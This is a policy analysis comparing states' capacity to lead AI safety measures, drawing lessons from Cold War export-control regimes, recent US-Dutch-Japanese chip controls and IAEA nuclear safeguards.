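| United States | 50, including the strongest | 72% | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | Micron (memory) | $10m a year | $285.9bn | Strong, but federal testing is voluntary |
| China | 30, about half a year behind | 10%, plus rented chips | Huawei, under 4% of Nvidia's output | Short of advanced memory | – | $12.4bn, without state funds | Strong over its own firms |
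| EU | 1 | Part of the 18% | – | ASML | – | About $15bn (Europe without the UK) | Duties on models sold in the EU |
| UK | 1 | Part of the 18% | – | – | £66m in 2025/26, 100+ technical staff | $5.9bn | Mainly its own market |
| Japan | None listed | Part of the 18% | Chip materials | Photoresists, wafers | – | $1.1bn | Mainly its own market |
| South Korea | 5 | Part of the 18% | Samsung | SK Hynix, Samsung (memory) | – | $1.8bn | Its own developers and market |
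| Taiwan | None listed | Part of the 18% | TSMC, almost all leading AI chips | – | – | Outside the top 15 | Over chipmakers more than developers |
| Netherlands | None | Part of the 18% | – | ASML | – | Outside the top 15 | Through EU law |
| Gulf states | None listed | Part of the 18%, with large plans | – | – | – | Saudi Arabia $2.0bn | Over data centres on their territory |

### Matching resources to measures

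Each measure requires only a few of the resources listed in the columns. Testing requires access to models and people who know how to examine them. Verifying limits on development requires control over chips and data centres, or at least the right to inspect them. Incident reporting requires legal power over the companies that hold the logs, and a modest budget for whoever receives the reports. An analyst can set a minimum for each necessary resource and rule out the candidates that fall short.

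| Measure | Resources that decide it | Strongest states | States that drop down the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Model access, skilled staff | UK, then the United States | China, Taiwan |
| Verification of limits | Chips, data centres | United States, China, Taiwan | UK |
| Incident reporting | Legal power over developers | United States, China, EU | UK, Taiwan |

Britain leads in testing because it already has the staff and the access. The United States could overtake it quickly because it has the developers and far more money. The British institute's budget is only about $80 million a year, less than a tenth of what private investors put into Japanese AI companies in 2025, so almost every state in the table could afford to fund testing. China ranks lower because American developers are unlikely to give its government their unreleased models, although it would be indispensable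 for testing Chinese models.

The United States ranks first for verification because it hosts most of the chips and its companies design them. China comes second because any limit on development would have to cover its data centres too. Taiwan moves up the ranking because TSMC's production records could help inspectors work out how many advanced chips exist. Data on South Korea's memory sales and the Netherlands' lithography machines could help with the same count, but less directly. Britain's testers would be useful advisers, but they could not provide the access to chips and data centres that verification mainly requires.

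Governments that can compel a developer to open its records have an advantage in incident reporting. The EU ranks above Taiwan at getting reports from companies, even though the EU has few frontier models and little computing power, and the whole industry depends on Taiwan's factories. A small country with none of these advantages could still run the database if developers' home governments agreed to send it their reports.

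### Common errors in reading the table

The table can show only that a candidate could afford a measure, though analysts often treat market share as evidence of willingness to fund one. American companies received about 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025 and British companies less than 2%, yet Britain spends about eight times as much on its testing institute as the United States does on its own. Investors in the American companies want a return, and nothing obliges them to pay for a public good.

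Another frequent mistake is counting announced data centres as built. A ranking by a data-centre company, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, has circulated widely. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, it shows the top ten countries operating the equivalent of 79 million H100s, more than four times Stanford HAI's total for the whole world at the end of 2025. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a Croatian report on the same ranking, puts the United States alone at 39.7 million. The ranking most likely included planned sites, which appear in the Epoch AI data it used.

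The Federal Reserve (2026) handled the same kind of data more carefully. It put existing and planned clusters in separate charts and left China out of the second because too little is known about its plans. Existing and planned capacity can differ substantially even at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028, and one report suggests that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but only the estimate of current capacity belongs in the table.

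Plans also shrink or fall behind schedule. In February 2025 the EU hoped to mobilise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The tender it opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money and relies on private investors for at least another €20 billion. Epoch AI warned in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt investment in the Gulf.

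A control point is a stage in making or running AI that few suppliers provide, so whoever holds it can restrict others. A government that holds one may still be unable to use it safely, which is easy to overlook. American export rules reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, which limits how freely even the Netherlands could use its position in lithography. Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their supply positions to pressure others at all, because that would invite a confrontation. It expects Washington might react even to a cautious joint effort by attaching conditions to advanced chips or using security ties to discourage members. Japan, for instance, supplies materials that American chip companies need, but its main national project for industrial AI plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

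## What export-control regimes show about leadership

Since the start of the Cold War, supplier countries have formed export-control regimes, in which they agree to keep certain goods from certain buyers. Every member gives up sales, and its restraint achieves little if another member fills the orders it refused. Somebody has to make it worthwhile for the others to hold back, so these regimes are fairly direct evidence of what turns capacity into leadership. Five questions help compare them: who started the regime, who paid, who could block it, what kept followers in, and what happened when members' interests diverged.

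### CoCom and American aid

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The United States started it with Britain and France, and it grew to seventeen members, including most of NATO and Japan. It had no treaty. Delegates met secretly in Paris and agreed on lists of goods for their governments to control under national law. Members argued little about weapons and nuclear materials but found it harder to agree on dual-use goods, such as computers and jet engines, which have both civilian and military uses.

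CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous. This was no problem at first, because Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war and depended on American aid (Bown, 2023). According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion from the United States in 1949, while its entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Washington gave most of the aid to rebuild Europe rather than to pay for the embargo, but it gave the allies a strong reason not to quarrel with the United States over trade worth much less.

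In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to communist states, but no president ever carried out the threat. Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, notes that some officials in the Commerce and Defense Departments suggested coercing the allies if talks failed. The State Department opposed coercion and prevailed.

After the fighting in Korea stopped, members' interests diverged and Britain proposed looser controls. In 1954 CoCom cut its lists from 474 items to 252. The United States had controlled another 113 items on its own, and it shortened its national list until it roughly matched CoCom's. In a tacit exchange, the other members improved their enforcement. The United States kept its followers by asking less of them. This is much as Stone and colleagues' model predicts for a leader whose power is shrinking, although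 one episode can't confirm the model.

### Why the allies stayed

By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid. CoCom still lasted almost forty more years, which suggests that aid was not the only thing holding it together. Most of the officials and business people whom the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed in West Germany, France and Japan still thought CoCom useful. None of these governments wanted to arm the Soviet Union. Japan could also cite CoCom's list as a reason for refusing when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell something sensitive. Secrecy helped, because some governments might have had to withdraw if they had been forced to defend the embargo at home.

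The office called these findings impressionistic but still concluded that American interest held CoCom together. This only partly supports Keohane's argument about institutions, because CoCom continued after the United States lost its financial leverage but never had to operate without American commitment.

The rules did little to constrain the United States. Members could ask permission to sell a listed item, and any other member could block the sale. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 such requests and rejected 31, none of them American. The United States had objected to 30 of the 31. Yet American exporters accounted for about half of the exceptions that CoCom approved in the 1970s, partly because they led the world in computers. American officials also took longer than anyone else to answer other members' requests. Some Europeans suspected that Washington was using the delays to protect American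 companies' sales. The office thought the charge might be unfounded, but suspicion alone can harm a leader that depends on voluntary cooperation.

American pressure outside CoCom had mixed results. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It knew Britain would refuse in CoCom, so it went through NATO instead. West Germany, which depended most on American protection, made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the order, and Italy and Japan also remained free to sell. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and prompted the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

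### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that new Soviet submarines had propellers so quiet that the submarines were hard to track. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state company, had sold the Soviet Union the computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make the propellers. Toshiba had turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. France excused the sales by saying that its machines only slightly exceeded the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway. Congress imposed trade sanctions on the Japanese and Norwegian companies in 1988.

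Toshiba's reasoning is the main danger for any arrangement that depends on its weakest member. A company that obeys while a competitor cheats loses the sale, and the buyer still gets the machine. An AI developer that heard a competitor was ignoring an agreed limit on training would face much the same choice. The affair also shows the risk of weak verification, since the United States learned of the breach from the submarines.

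CoCom's effectiveness is hard to judge. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated, using documents from a Soviet defector, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both estimates come from an institution that favored strict controls. Lind and Mastanduno think controls probably helped, but they give more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb the technology it obtained. They warn that Chinese firms are much better at absorbing technology, so the same leaks would matter more today.

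### Three regimes against particular weapons

CoCom targeted a rival superpower. Three later regimes restrict the spread of particular weapons, whoever the buyer is. All three are informal and work by consensus.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Missile Technology Control Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The United States and six other suppliers, including the Soviet Union, after India's nuclear test in 1974 | Australia in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran | The G7 in 1987 |
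| Who pays | Exporters of reactors, fuel and equipment | Exporters of chemicals and biological equipment, with Australia running the secretariat | Exporters of missiles, space rockets and large drones |
| Who can block changes | Any member | Any member | Any member |
| What keeps followers in | Assurance that competing suppliers impose the same conditions | A common list, and agreement not to undercut another member's refusal | A common list, and American sanctions on foreign firms that sell listed items |
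| When interests diverged | In 2008 the United States persuaded the others to exempt India from a central rule | Each government kept the final decision on its own licences | In 2020 the United States loosened its own reading of the rules on drones after failing to win a consensus |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the most relevant precedent for cooperation between rivals. It was formed after India made a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which alarmed governments that exported nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union could both join because neither wanted more nuclear powers and the rules did not limit their own arsenals. The United States and China would be in a similar position if they worked together to keep dangerous AI tools from terrorists, but not if they agreed to limit their own models.

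A middle power could start the Australia Group because the group needed little from a leader. Several countries had already begun to restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. Australia brought the suppliers together, and it has chaired the group and handled its administrative work ever since. Young calls this entrepreneurial leadership. It was enough because the members had mostly accepted the burden of restricting exports before they met, and none of them had to give up much.

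The other two regimes suggest that a leader's commitment weakens when its own rules get in its way. India's nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and 34 years after the test the United States, the group's main founder, asked it to waive a rule for India. The United States also reinterpreted its obligations on drones so that it could sell more of them. Both regimes survived, but an analyst judging a candidate's credibility should look at such exceptions before considering how long an arrangement has lasted.

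### Wassenaar and the rival's veto

CoCom had little purpose once the Cold War ended. According to Lipson (1999), its members agreed in November 1993 to replace it with a body concerned with the spread of weapons. Governments settled the terms in December 1995 and established the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996. It covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China.

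The Wassenaar Arrangement has no leader, places little burden on any member, and names no target country. Members keep a common control list and exchange information about their exports, but each government decides whether to sell. They can change the list only by consensus, so Russia has been able to block additions since its invasion of Ukraine turned the other members against it. Russia has also obstructed the entry of new members, including Montenegro, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members cannot expel Russia without its consent. According to an analysis cited by WorldECR (2024), Russia stays partly to veto proposals that could harm its interests.

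Members that want tighter controls have bypassed the veto. In 2024 some of them began applying matching national controls on technologies such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 the European Commission expanded the EU's own list to include several items that Russia had blocked, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, found that Wassenaar and the three weapons regimes all still made small updates to their lists in 2025.

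A rival's veto therefore matters less when the willing members can act without the rival. Any group of suppliers can refuse to sell, even if Russia objects. But if China vetoed a proposal to verify limits on AI development, the other members could not get the same result by adopting it among themselves, because they would have no access to Chinese data centres.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to align

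On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It had consulted its allies but acted alone. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two reasons for acting alone. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and the United States wanted to show that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

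This was risky because Dutch and Japanese companies could have developed substitutes for the American machines. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace those machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American companies would then have lost their Chinese customers and gained stronger competitors, without the controls holding China back for long. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that the Netherlands and Japan would not supply substitutes and would restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines.

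The United States made it easier for other governments to agree. The governments kept the terms quiet, and when the Dutch and Japanese announced their controls in March, neither named China, probably to reduce the risk of retaliation, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Washington also gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year permissions to keep equipping their factories in China.

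American officials even seem to have chosen their justification to suit Dutch law. The machines were not on Wassenaar's list, where Russia could block any addition, and EU-wide controls would have needed every member state's consent. However, EU law lets a single government restrict goods that might help a country build nuclear weapons or missiles. By stressing that China used advanced chips in weapons research, Washington reminded the Dutch cabinet that it could act without a vote in parliament. CSIS pieced some of this together before the Dutch rules came out, so its account of American motives is partly inference. But it shows that a leader has to find a way for each follower to agree, which is work that doesn't appear in a table of capacities.

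### What its monopoly gave the Netherlands

ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the strongest control point in the chip industry. The Netherlands approved an EUV export to China in 2018. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* describes how American officials then lobbied against the export, and how defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington. The Dutch stopped granting such licences in 2019. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reported that the American ambassador confirmed the pressure in a newspaper interview in January 2020.

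The next dispute concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for the more advanced ones. That October the United States imposed its own restrictions on two older models, arguing that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report, the Dutch government took over licensing of these models in September 2024 by copying the relevant American wording into its own rules. The Netherlands therefore regained control over licensing but kept the restrictions that Washington wanted.

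Because ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, the United States had to ask for Dutch cooperation. The Dutch also kept formal control of their licences. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* cites two analysts who see this dependence as a source of European leverage. But the blogger guywj argues in *The Future’s Not Set* that ASML has yielded almost no real leverage, because the United States can retaliate in security, finance and trade. The blogger proposes that middle powers pool their control points and use them to bargain for access to frontier models.

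The record so far supports the sceptic, but it is a poor test. If the Dutch government ever demanded much in return for its cooperation, it did so privately. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports critics' view that the government let Washington push it around. The case shows that a monopoly does not protect a small ally from pressure, but not what that ally would have gained by bargaining hard or alongside others.

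The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, may be a better test. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, after which the United States could extend its own rules to their machines if they had not complied. The bill would also end servicing of machines already in China. The Dutch government formally rejected it in November and called its reach into other countries unacceptable, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, and its finance chief said a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14–15%.

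Dutch resistance has grown partly because the United States no longer seems to be sharing the cost of export controls. The argument that it was doing so helped to win allies in 2022. In January 2026 Washington replaced its presumption against exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. IO+ reports that Nvidia could keep selling advanced chips there if it gave the American government a quarter of the proceeds. A Dutch minister now has to explain why ASML should stop selling older machines to China while Nvidia sells advanced chips there.

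### Effects and evasion

The restriction on EUV machines has held, and ASML has never shipped one to China. But Chinese chipmakers turned to older DUV machines, and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. By exposing each wafer several times, they can use these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The method costs more and yields fewer usable chips.

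Export controls have hurt Chinese hardware more than Chinese AI. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about half a year, partly because of distillation, smuggling and rented chips. Neither gap shows how far China would have got without the controls. The Dutch government fears that stricter controls would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign machines.

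Evaders tend to exploit gaps in each rule. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have obtained Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, although the scale is unknown. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in guidance that such sales already needed a licence. The bureau has also widened the rules, extending licensing requirements to 43 more countries in October 2023 and adding 24 types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

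Lind and Mastanduno expect this growth to continue, because they saw the same thing in CoCom. Civilian technology is hard to separate from military technology, politicians reach for export controls in a crisis, and people in Washington don't want to look soft on a rival. A former Biden administration official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." The more goods a regime covers, the more its followers lose and the more licences officials have to process. A narrow AI safety agreement on testing or incidents could gather unrelated demands in the same way.

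### Control over rented chips

The November 2026 rule extends controls beyond chip shipments to who uses the chips remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describe its terms. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule limits unlicensed access by companies from China and certain other countries to the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

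The rule also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that later starts renting them to such customers above the limit must get permission, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Separately, many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. The department says it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

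No other government had a vote on this. Foreign data-centre operators bear much of the burden, and they comply because they need American chips. In Snidal's terms, this is coercive leadership, whereas the 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan at least required their agreement. The restriction may also lack a firm legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this.

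Even so, some governments are adjusting. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Malaysia may simply want to avoid American penalties, but an inspector checking a limit on AI training would want the same information.

### From denying goods to accepting limits

The lessons of these cases apply only partly to AI safety. Export controls deny goods and technology to outsiders, and they work best when members have a lead they want to keep. The leader gives up some sales, but its own weapons programmes and laboratories carry on as before. Safety measures often require the leader to restrain itself, open its records or slow its own companies. American interest held CoCom together, but that is little evidence of whether the United States would let foreign inspectors into an American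 data centre.

Another difference is that a limit on AI development would fail without China's consent, while CoCom did not need the Soviet Union's consent and the chip controls did not need China's. Export controls can also make China's consent to a limit harder to get, because a government that believes the United States wants to hold it back will probably see a safety proposal as another attempt to do so.

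The lessons about followers apply better to AI safety, since allies have much the same reasons to doubt a leader in either field. They notice whether it pays its share and whether it exempts its own firms. They will also want assurance, which Toshiba lacked, that competitors face the same rules. A joint testing scheme among American allies could borrow much from CoCom, including its willingness to shorten its control list when members objected.

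### Using supply to support a safety agreement

One reply to these doubts is that suppliers can attach conditions to chip sales as well as block them. They could sell to any country that agrees to a safety measure, such as registering large data centres or letting inspectors check the biggest training runs. A buyer that broke the agreement would lose access to new chips, spare parts and repairs. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already make important nuclear exports conditional on international inspections. The buyer gets something in return for accepting inspections, and the suppliers don't have to devise a punishment after a breach.

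For AI, this would probably work best with countries that buy most of their chips abroad. The November rule is a start, since it requires suppliers to know who uses a data centre. Control over servicing may give more lasting leverage over chip factories than control over new sales. Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance the output of Chinese factories would start to deteriorate within 12–18 months. Installed AI chips, however, can keep running for years without their maker's help.

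The method is much weaker against China and the United States themselves. China would have a reason to accept a condition only if it believed that complying would get it the chips, and American policy has given it little reason to believe that. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again by August, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. After seeing a control change with the trade talks, China may doubt that good behaviour on safety would do much to secure its access to chips. It can also keep developing its own chips, as the Soviet Union did with steel pipe.

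Foreign suppliers could in theory attach conditions to what they sell the United States, but the Dutch experience suggests that few would dare to do so alone. China has already won a concession from the United States. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, minerals that much high-technology manufacturing requires, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Each side held something the other needed, and both suspensions were temporary. A safety agreement could rest on a similar exchange, but it would have to last longer than a year, and each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

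## What nuclear safeguards show about leadership

Since the late 1950s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the UN system, has used accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Unlike export controls, which work without the buyer's consent, safeguards require a government to let foreign inspectors into its own plants. The United States and the Soviet Union did the most to build the system, although they were rivals throughout. It took them more than twenty years, and the first American proposal failed.

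### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented that proposal to a twelve-member UN commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch argued that this would simplify inspection, because a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would be an obvious warning sign.

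Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how only after the controls and punishments were in place. Other countries would therefore have to accept the controls while the Americans still had the bomb. Baruch also wanted to end the Security Council veto over punishing violators, but that veto protected the Soviet Union.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed its own plan, which called for banning the weapons first. In October its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a way to keep a monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Ten members of the commission voted for its final report in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the American plan had no prospect of being adopted by early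 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

Baruch had weaker support than his ten votes suggest. TIME's contemporary report *The Inflexibles* describes how Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had complained about American inflexibility. Only Australia and Brazil backed his demand for an immediate vote, and he had to accept a Canadian amendment that sent the text back to a committee.

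Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. But the order of the sacrifices made it easy for the Soviet Union to justify refusing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. A plan that let American developers keep their strongest models until inspectors had full access to Chinese data centres would have the same flaw.

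### Atoms for Peace and the new agency

President Eisenhower tried a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. David Fischer, a diplomat who helped negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and later worked there for more than twenty years, recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency. The chief one was to shrink American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither side could launch a knockout blow. When the agency opened in 1957, none of the four tasks was likely to be achieved soon.

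The offer of civilian technology remained in the agency's statute, which gave the agency the task of spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy while trying to ensure that its help served no military purpose. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that 81 nations approved the statute unanimously in October 1956. Eisenhower's approach required much less of other governments than Baruch's had. They could keep their own nuclear industries and get help in building them, and this time the Soviet Union joined.

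Safeguards were weak at first because they covered only individual plants or supplies of fuel. The United States also sold nuclear technology under its own agreements, with its own inspectors. For years it tried to get other Western suppliers to require the same checks, so that none could win sales by demanding fewer, but they disagreed about how intrusive the checks should be. In 1957 France offered to accept Canadian controls on uranium if Canada charged less than the price of uranium without controls, but Canada refused.

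The suppliers eventually settled on a common position, and in 1961 the IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules. The Kennedy administration then debated whether to force America's customers to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. It decided to rely generally on persuasion, because many governments had misgivings about the agency. As the United States transferred its agreements to the IAEA, it gave up direct control over inspections and gave the agency work that would establish its authority. American officials had seen safeguards as a stopgap until disarmament, and did not foresee that a global treaty would soon depend on them.

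### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland was the first country to propose the treaty. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the idea at the UN in 1958. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not acquire any. Ireland had no nuclear weapons to give up and could not have paid for inspections, so it contributed what Young calls intellectual and entrepreneurial leadership.

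The two superpowers took several more years to act on the idea. Fischer traces their interest to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and to the first nuclear tests by France in 1960 and China in 1964. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped the plan, the two governments presented identical draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967.

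The non-nuclear states could not rewrite the central rule, but they won several changes before the treaty was finished in 1968. The first drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and others pressed for an obligation, and the final text commits all members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The drafts would also have bound members indefinitely. The final treaty instead ran for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The non-nuclear states also obtained a stronger promise of help with civilian technology, but they got no timetable for disarmament and no guarantee in the treaty that nuclear states would protect them.

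Safeguards were so contentious that the August 1967 drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the article on them blank. West Germany and Japan, among others, worried that inspections would burden their industries but not their American competitors. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to IAEA inspectors. Because both countries already had bombs, these inspections did little to stop the spread of weapons, but the offer gave other industrial countries some assurance of equal treatment. The United States could make a similar offer on AI by opening its own developers to foreign testers before asking other countries to do the same.

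In 1967, Mexico led Latin American governments in agreeing to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, without waiting for the superpowers. The global Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a year later. Governments in Africa, South-East Asia and the South Pacific later concluded similar regional treaties. Middle powers can limit what happens on their own territory in this way, but a region that agreed to host no dangerous AI training would still be exposed to models from elsewhere.

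### How safeguards work

The treaty required much broader checks than the agency had carried out before. Under the model agreement of the early 1970s, a non-nuclear state accepts comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country. The procedure has five main steps.

1. Declaration: the government tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how the plants that handle it are designed.
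2. Accounting: plant operators record what comes in and goes out, and measure their stock at regular intervals.
3. Surveillance: the agency fits seals and cameras that would show whether anyone had moved material between visits.
4. Inspection: inspectors compare the records with the material, take their own measurements, and follow up discrepancies.
5. Referral: the agency reports to its Board of Governors, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

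The accounting depends on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If its measured stock is 515 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for. That gap is worrying because the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. But a 1% error in measuring the 800 kg received would also come to 8 kg. Inspectors can't tell from the sum alone whether the gap comes from theft or measurement error, so they also need the seals and cameras.

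Referral to the Security Council is the weakest step. The IAEA's Board has 35 members, 13 of them chosen for their nuclear capability (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The Board can find that a state has broken the rules, but the agency cannot stop or punish an offender (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024, in a review of a history of the IAEA). Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and its permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves or their allies. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto, but the system went ahead only because it left the veto in place.

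*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Iran as a case where inspectors found violations but the consequences took decades. A state can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that such withdrawals have had limited consequences. Safeguards therefore mainly provide a warning that other governments still have to act on.

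### Who pays and who benefits

The IAEA's regular budget is somewhat over €400 million a year, and safeguards take more than a third of it. Members contribute according to their ability to pay, and poorer countries pay a reduced charge for safeguards. The United States has long paid about a quarter of the regular budget, roughly ten times what it gives its own AI testing centre. It also supplies equipment, training and experts beyond its dues.

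The United States pays a disproportionate share of the bill, but other countries still pay three quarters of it. The arrangement is closer to Snidal's small group than to Kindleberger's single stabiliser, because a few rich countries could keep inspections going if the United States paid less. They would find it harder to replace American diplomatic pressure and intelligence.

Non-nuclear states get help with civilian technology in return for accepting inspections. According to Fischer, only a few of the agency's assistance projects have involved nuclear power. Far more have dealt with other uses of radiation and radioactive materials, such as in medicine and farming. Many developing countries resent that this assistance depends mostly on voluntary contributions, while mandatory dues fund inspections. Non-nuclear states also get assurance that their neighbours are not secretly building bombs,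 which is valuable even if the nuclear powers never disarm.

An AI agency would need to offer its members something comparable. Access to chips or models is the obvious candidate, but a government might also value knowing that a neighbour was not training a dangerous model. Inspectors could provide that assurance only if they could find activity the neighbour had not declared.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

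After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting comprehensive safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency had focused on material Iraq declared. It could check whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had little means of finding out whether they were complete. An AI safety system that inspected only registered data centres would likewise have little means of finding unregistered ones.

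The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, in which even a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal what a plant has been doing. But governments have to agree to the protocol separately, and some with substantial nuclear industries, including Brazil, have long declined.

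The IAEA also depends on help from governments. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the agency discovered the secret work in Iraq and Iran partly through intelligence services and whistleblowers. Sharing intelligence gives a leading state another way to contribute, but also influence over whom inspectors suspect. In early 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, while the American government wrongly insisted that there was one. The leader's intelligence is therefore more useful if an independent body can test it and is free to disagree.

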